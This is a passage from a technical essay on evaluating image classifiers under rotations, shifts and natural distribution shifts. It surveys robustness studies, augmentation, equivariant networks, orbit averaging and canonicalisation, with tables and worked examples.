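Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion about tests with artificially changed pictures. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. In the synthetic conditions, a program had altered existing pictures. The alterations included 38 types of damage (such as noise, blur and fog), a change of artistic style, and adversarial attacks, which alter pixels slightly to cause errors. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures from other sources, such as ObjectNet, video frames, and ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

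Their main idea was to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better everywhere, so Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the old ones, using only classifiers with standard training. They define effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on the new pictures) − β(accuracy on the old pictures)

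Suppose classifiers with 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 68% on a new test set. A classifier that gets 80% on ImageNet and 71% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points. A second classifier that gets 85% and 73% is more accurate on both sets, but it has no effective robustness if classifiers with 85% on ImageNet typically get 73% on the new set.

Taori and colleagues then examined whether classifiers that withstood synthetic changes also had effective robustness to natural ones. The table gives the correlations.

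| Natural test set | Noise, blur and other damage | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted robustness to natural ones for the new photographs. The link was stronger for video frames, perhaps because these also contain blur and compression damage.

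In another test, a classifier had to label all of up to 20 similar frames near a chosen frame correctly, which is a natural counterpart of worst-case accuracy. Classifiers trained against adversarial attacks did better on this test than expected from their accuracy on the chosen frame, by an average of 6.7 points on one of the two video collections. But for ResNet-50, such training lowered accuracy on the chosen frame by 8.5 points on average compared with ordinary training. A classifier whose accuracy drops less can therefore still make more mistakes if it starts much lower.

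None of the synthetic changes were rotations or shifts, so the study is only indirect evidence about symmetry tests. Taori and colleagues also point out that averaging over many kinds of synthetic change could hide one kind that predicts natural robustness. When they examined the changes one at a time, some predicted natural robustness better than others, but none predicted it consistently.

The studies by Deng and Taori conflict less than they appear to, because Deng and colleagues did not control for accuracy on ImageNet. Among Taori and colleagues' standard classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet, a correlation of about 0.97. Effective invariance on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on ImageNet. Even if effective invariance gave no further information about accuracy on ObjectNet, the two would have a correlation of about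 0.93 × 0.97, or 0.90. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different classifiers, but it shows that a symmetry score can correlate very highly with accuracy on ObjectNet even if it adds nothing to what accuracy on ImageNet already predicts.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw a correlation shrink in this way. Across 39 classifiers, average robustness correlated at 0.73 with performance on 19 other tasks after a little retraining. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness scores, the correlation fell to 0.12. Most of the robustness measures also added little to ImageNet accuracy in distinguishing different kinds of classifier. Measures based on new datasets or videos added more than those based on altered ImageNet pictures.

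A tester could therefore check whether a rotation score is useful by comparing it with effective robustness instead of raw accuracy. A clear correlation would mean that the score provides information that an ordinary test does not.

### Controlled changes of size, position and angle

Natural test sets usually change many things at once, so they don't show which change caused an error. Djolonga and colleagues built a dataset called SI-Score that changes one thing at a time. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 plain backgrounds, such as landscapes without prominent objects, making 611,608 pictures. One part varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the picture. Another places an upright object at 441 positions, and a third rotates a centred object by 18 different angles.

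They used the dataset to study how training on more pictures affects a network. As the first training set grew, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes, and this effect was stronger for a larger network. In a related experiment, the larger network trained on 13 million pictures instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps. Its errors on most of the natural test sets fell by 20% to 30%. So invariance and natural robustness improved together, but the extra training could have caused both, as it could in Deng and colleagues' study.

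In a follow-up, *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) took more care to separate invariance from accuracy. They divided a network's accuracy at each object position by its accuracy at its best position, and mostly compared networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. Vision transformers did relatively better than convolutional networks when the object was near the edge of the image. CLIP was slightly less sensitive to position than a standard ResNet-50, although the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points higher.

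The CLIP result is slight evidence for symmetry tests. CLIP looked weaker on ImageNet accuracy, but it was less sensitive to object position, and Yung and colleagues note that its makers had also reported relatively good results on robustness benchmarks. In this case, a position test would have correctly suggested that CLIP was relatively robust. However, CLIP's different training could again explain both its lower sensitivity to position and its benchmark results. Pasted objects may also affect some networks more than others, which is why Yung and colleagues compare networks and put less weight on absolute scores.

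### Shifts that no known symmetry generates

Transforming a test set changes how often each version in an orbit appears, but it doesn't add any orbits. If no original photograph shows a travel mug with a lid, no rotated copy will either, so the test can't show whether a classifier recognises such mugs.

Backgrounds are a partial exception. SI-Score stores objects and backgrounds separately, so one background can be swapped for another. Exchanging backgrounds within a fixed list is a permutation that leaves the object's class unchanged. But an ordinary photograph doesn't record what is behind the object, and a list of 867 landscapes doesn't include scenes such as a crowded kitchen. ObjectNet varies the poses of objects as well as their surroundings, which could be one reason a rotation score correlated so strongly with accuracy there.

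Differences between laboratories are also hard to describe as a group of transformations. A new scanner can change colour, sharpness and noise together, and the changes depend on the machine and the tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten publicly available networks and concluded that current pathology foundation models are not robust to differences between medical centres. Stain normalisation reduces the colour differences, but testing the rest requires slides from other centres. Testing differences between countries likewise requires data from other countries, and Deng and colleagues say their ImageNet test sets leave out this kind of shift.

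Symmetry tests cannot detect a change in label definitions, because every transformed example keeps its old label. If a shop starts to file mugs separately from cups, the rotated photographs of mugs will still be labelled "cup", and a classifier that follows the old rule will be marked correct on all of them. Taori and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with YTBB-Robust, whose categories do not match ImageNet's well. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy there less closely than on their other new test sets, and they think the mismatch is the likely reason. To detect a change in definitions, someone has to label new examples under the new definition.

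## What changes once a model is made invariant

A symmetry test measures behaviour under distribution shift only if its transformations are absent from the training data. Once an engineer adds rotated copies to that data, the same test shows whether adding them worked. Suppose two classifiers each get 84% of sideways cups right, but one trained only on upright photographs and the other on cups in every orientation. The first classifier's score shows how well it handles an unfamiliar condition. The second's is close to an ordinary test result, so it is weak evidence of how that classifier would handle conditions it hasn't trained on.

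Measuring shift after a repair therefore requires transformations that the engineer held out of training. For a network trained on quarter turns, a 92-degree rotation is hardly new, but a change of viewpoint is, because rotating a flat picture cannot produce it. A combination can also be new if a network trained on rotated copies and on shifted copies but never on copies with both changes. Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network failed on many digits only when they were both rotated and shifted. Many training programs crop and mirror photographs at random, so mirrored pictures may be familiar even to a network that nobody tried to make invariant.

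### Scoring seen and unseen transformations separately

A test report could list every transformation used in training, with its range, interpolation method and border filling, and give scores for these transformations separately from the others. The table shows such a report, with invented figures, for a classifier trained on image copies rotated by quarter turns.

| Test transformations | In training? | Orbit-average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency |
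|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | yes | 84% | 79% | 95% |
| Rotations of 20 to 70 degrees | no | 71% | 48% | 83% |
| New camera viewpoints | no | 58% | 31% | 70% |

The mean of the three orbit-average accuracies is 71%, which doesn't show the classifier's weakness on new viewpoints. An engineer could also raise that mean by training on more angles, even if the classifier got no better at anything it hadn't trained on.

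Some repairs change the network's design or add a step before it. Such a network can handle sideways cups even if all its training pictures were upright, so the report should also list the transformations the design covers. If a company doesn't publish its training data, the entry for that data should be "unknown".

Exact invariance makes most of these scores redundant. An invariant classifier gives the same output for every image in an orbit, so it is right on every version of an image or on none. Its consistency is 100%, and its orbit-average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and accuracy on the original images are all equal. Any gap between these accuracies shows how far a repair falls short of exact invariance.

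### Training on transformed copies

Data augmentation is the simplest fix, but it does not guarantee invariance. It lowers the average error on the transformed copies sampled during training, but the network can still give different outputs for two versions of a new image.

Lawrence and colleagues trained networks with and without random transformations and tested them on both original and transformed data. They used quarter turns for MNIST and 3D rotations for ModelNet40.

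| Training data | MNIST, original test | MNIST, transformed test | ModelNet40, original test | ModelNet40, transformed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 40.7% | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Transformed | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Augmentation almost removed the gap between the two tests, but on ModelNet40 it lowered the score on the original test set by 16 points. This is probably because the curators aligned the objects in a way that gives clues to their class, and random rotation removes those clues. Wrong labels can't explain the drop, because a rotated chair is still a chair. Whether the drop is a real loss depends on whether future files will be aligned the same way.

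Something similar can happen with crystals written as text. Lawrence and colleagues cite earlier work in which shuffling the order of the atoms made a language model worse at generating crystals, although the order has no physical meaning.

Alignment alone doesn't make augmentation harmful. The molecules in QM7b are also strongly aligned, but training on rotated copies roughly halved the error in predicted dipole moments on the original test set, from 0.100 to 0.052 atomic units. The molecules' original orientation carried almost no information about the dipole moment. An engineer should therefore check whether orientation predicts the label before adding rotated copies.

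Lawrence and colleagues also prove that augmentation can do harm in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They assume that the true answer depends only on invariant features, but that the data also contain features that change when the input is transformed. When there are fewer features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, however, augmentation always lowers the expected error, even if the data have a preferred orientation.

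Augmentation can raise the error when there are more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of large neural networks. A non-invariant feature that nearly always rises and falls with an invariant one gives the regression a second measurement of the same signal. Random transformations break this correlation, so the regression can no longer use the second measurement. If there are only a few such correlations and they are strong, the predictions are right on average with or without augmentation, but augmentation makes them vary more from one training set to the next.

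In this linear setting, training on all transformed copies gives the same result as allowing only invariant functions, so building in the symmetry should lose the same information as training on the copies. This fits the ModelNet40 results, where a network with built-in rotation symmetry scored 60.1%.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

The way layers share weights in an equivariant architecture guarantees how its output responds when the input is transformed. Ordinary vision transformers lack this guarantee, partly because of their positional encodings. These are learned lists of numbers, one for each location, that the network adds to its description of the patch there. Rotating the image moves patches to locations with different lists, so the output can change.

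*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives two patch locations the same encoding if quarter turns move one to the other. In an N×N grid of patches, numbered from 0, the patch at (i, j) shares its encoding with those at (j, N−1−i), (N−1−i, N−1−j) and (N−1−j, i). For example, with 14 patches per side, (0, 3) shares its encoding with (3, 13), (13, 10) and (10, 0).

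*REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) removes positional encodings and uses convolutions to represent position instead. The first layer applies each small filter in several orientations (four for quarter turns) and keeps a separate feature map for each. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, the four maps turn and change places, but their values stay the same. Later layers preserve this pattern. A final step combines the maps without regard to their order, so the model gives the same label for every quarter turn.

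The guarantee of invariance covers only the chosen group, and pixel effects can weaken it. Zaheer and colleagues found that equivariant networks were 100% consistent under quarter turns on three small-image datasets, compared with 84% to 94% for ordinary transformers trained without augmentation. With a group of eight rotations, which needs interpolation at 45 degrees, consistency on handwritten digits was 99.4%. A version for tissue images that reduced the resolution in its first layer was only 99.5% consistent, even under quarter turns. At random angles, many of them outside the built-in groups, the equivariant networks averaged 97% and the ordinary ones 85%.

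Both studies also trained networks on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ordinary validation photographs.

| Study | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaheer and colleagues | ViT-S, trained with rotations and flips | 22 million | 72.1% |
| Zaheer and colleagues | equivariant ResNet | 11 million | 77.4% |
| Zaheer and colleagues | REViT | 18 million | 79.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | ViT-S | 22 million | 78.2% |
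| Fu and colleagues | equivariant ViT-S | 17 million | 78.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | ViT-B | 87 million | 77.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | equivariant ViT-B | 38 million | 80.3% |

Zaheer and colleagues report no accuracy on rotated ImageNet photographs. They tested the equivariance of an untrained REViT on ImageNet pictures, comparing features instead of labels, and found small but nonzero errors. If the trained network is nearly invariant, it should also classify about 79% of quarter-turned photographs correctly.

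REViT's 7-point lead over the augmented ViT-S also overstates the benefit of built-in symmetry for upright photographs. Fu and colleagues list two ordinary transformers of the same size at 78.2% and 79.9%, compared with 72.1% for the augmented ViT-S. The training methods differ, and training on rotated copies may itself have lowered the ViT-S's accuracy. Fu and colleagues' comparisons between ordinary and equivariant versions of the same design are more informative. The equivariant versions did better by 0.1 to 3.1 points, so built-in invariance need not reduce accuracy on upright photographs.

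The advantage of equivariance may depend on the amount of training data. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, compared small transformers on aerial photographs of 38 kinds of scene. The equivariant ones were clearly better when every model trained on 10% of the training pictures, but all the variants performed almost identically with the full training set. None had more than half a million parameters, so larger networks may behave differently.

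Ông and Bökman also prove that enlarging the symmetry group of a fixed design can only shrink the set of functions it can compute. This helps if the lost functions are wrong ones. But if the symmetry changes the correct label, as when a half turn makes a printed 6 into a 9, the model will make errors that training cannot remove.

Built-in symmetry also takes more computation. In one comparison on small images, the network of Zaheer and colleagues needed 29 million multiplications and additions without rotations, 116 million with four rotations, and 233 million with eight.

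### Averaging over the orbit

An engineer can also leave the network unchanged, run it on every version of the input and average the outputs. If the group is finite and its transformations are exact, the averaged output is exactly invariant. This requires one run per version, which means four runs for quarter turns and eight if reflections are added.

Averaging does not always make the classifier more accurate. In the earlier example of four photographs, the classifier got A right in all four orientations, B in three, C in two and D only when upright. Suppose it takes a majority vote over the orientations, and its wrong answers for any one photograph are all the same. It then gets A and B right in every orientation, gets D wrong in every orientation, and has a tied vote on C. If the tie is resolved to the wrong answer, worst-case accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, but orbit-average accuracy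 falls from 62.5% to 50% and accuracy on the upright photographs falls from 100% to 50%.

Linear regression can have the same problem. Suppose the correct answer is u, and a second feature v changes sign when the input is mirrored. In the training data v is almost equal to u, so the regression may produce the formula 3u − 2v. This gives roughly u on the original inputs but roughly 5u on the mirrored ones. Averaging the two predictions gives roughly 3u, which is wrong for both. According to a formula from Lawrence and colleagues, if u and v have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, averaging makes the expected error on the original data about 25 times as large. Training on mirrored copies would have avoided this by removing v from the formula.

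Averaging often helps on photographs. Singhal and colleagues tested it with CLIP on pictures rotated by random multiples of 45 degrees and compared it with their canonicaliser, FoCal.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 65.4% | 50.6% | 93.4% |
| Averaging | 82.8% | 61.7% | 96.6% |
| FoCal | 93.7% | 76.2% | 97.5% |

Averaging probably did worse than FoCal because it mixes CLIP's good answers for upright pictures with its poor answers for the other orientations.

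### Moving the input to a standard version

A canonicaliser chooses one version of the input and gives only that version to the classifier. One way to choose is to define an energy E, a function that assigns a number to every picture, and take the version with the lowest energy:

t\* = the t in G for which E(tx) is smallest

The final output is f(t\*x), where f is the classifier. To see why this is invariant, suppose the four orientations of a cup have energies of 2, 5, 4 and 6. Whichever orientation is the input, the canonicaliser compares the same four pictures and selects the one with energy 2, so f always receives the same picture. Neither E nor f has to be invariant, but the transformations must be exactly reversible and ties must be broken consistently.

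The classifier can still get the chosen version wrong. If the upside-down cup has the lowest energy, the classifier receives that picture for all four orientations. If it mistakes the picture for a bell, it will output "bell" every time. Singhal and colleagues therefore assume that at least one version resembles ordinary pictures, that such versions have lower energy than unusual ones, and that the classifier works best on the ordinary-looking versions.

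FoCal (2025) computes its energy from two models that have already learned what ordinary pictures look like. One part of the energy uses CLIP's scores for how well a picture matches each class name. It is the average score minus half of the highest score, so it is low if the picture fits one class well and the others badly. The other part uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. FoCal adds noise to the picture and measures the generator's error in predicting that noise, which tends to be smaller for typical pictures. In one test, the two parts together found the right orientation for 89.5% of the pictures, compared with 68.9% for CLIP alone and 82.7% for the generator alone.

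To save computation, Singhal and colleagues used only the CLIP part on ImageNet. The rotations were again multiples of 45 degrees.

| Network | Upright, no repair | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, no repair | Rotated, FoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

FoCal lowers accuracy on upright photographs because it sometimes turns them the wrong way. These figures imply that it still raises ResNet-50's overall accuracy if fewer than about 65% of the photographs are upright and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven orientations. For CLIP, the limit is about 81%.

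The test used the same eight rotations that FoCal searches, so it checks the repair but doesn't measure how the model handles a new shift. A photograph tilted by 20 degrees would be a harder test, because rotating it by multiples of 45 degrees gives tilts of 20, 65, 110 degrees and so on, none of which is upright.

FoCal can also search over changes that do not form a group of exact transformations, but invariance is then no longer guaranteed. To handle new viewpoints, it uses a program that builds a three-dimensional model from one picture and draws it from 60 directions. On a filtered set of computer models, this raised accuracy for the worst viewpoint from 12% to 62%. The method took about 13 seconds per picture, compared with half a second for flat rotations. Searching eight rotations with CLIP alone takes about eight times the computation of a single run, the same as averaging over them.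 Singhal and colleagues estimate that also using the image generator would take about 56 times the computation of a single run.

Shifman and Weiss's crop selection applies a similar idea to camera-like shifts. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of a photograph, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. If the camera moves by one pixel, most of the crops are still available, so the rule usually chooses the same one and the network receives identical pixels.

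Suppose, for simplicity, that the crop can move only sideways and has 33 possible positions. A one-pixel shift removes one crop and adds another, so the original and shifted photographs contain 34 different crops between them. The choice changes only if the best of the 34 is the one removed or the one added. If all are equally likely to be best, the chance of this is 2/34, or about 6%. With 65 positions it falls to 3%. But more positions require a smaller crop, which shows less of the scene. Shifman and Weiss report that their method reduced to less than 5% the share of photographs on which a one-pixel shift could fool leading models, while classification accuracy fell by about 1%.

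### Robustness to small pixel changes

Making a classifier more robust to rotations can make it more vulnerable to small changes in pixel brightness, and vice versa. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel changes on MNIST lowered worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts. In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found that networks became less robust to pixel changes as they were trained on larger rotations, and less robust to rotations and shifts as they were trained against larger pixel changes. They also proved that the trade-off exists in a simple statistical model.

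A four-pixel example shows how such a conflict can arise. In class A, the two top pixels have a brightness of 0.8 and the two bottom pixels 0.3. In class B, the top pixels are at 0.2 and the bottom pixels at 0.7. A classifier that only checks which half is brighter classifies both correctly, and it still does if every pixel changes by less than 0.25.

Suppose the classifier must also be invariant under half turns. Turning the class B picture upside down gives 0.7 at the top and 0.2 at the bottom, which is almost the same as class A. Darkening every pixel of A by 0.05 and brightening every pixel of the turned B by 0.05 makes the two pictures identical, with 0.75 at the top and 0.25 at the bottom. Any invariant classifier must therefore misclassify at least one of them after a change of 0.05 per pixel, a fifth of what the other classifier could tolerate.

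The conflict arises here because the classes differ mostly in orientation. It would be much weaker if they also differed strongly in something rotation doesn't change, such as average brightness. Training can also reduce the trade-off in practice. Kamath and colleagues improved both kinds of robustness at once by starting training with small rotations and pixel changes and gradually making them larger. A tester evaluating a rotation repair should therefore include small pixel changes in the held-out tests and run them on the classifier before and after the repair.
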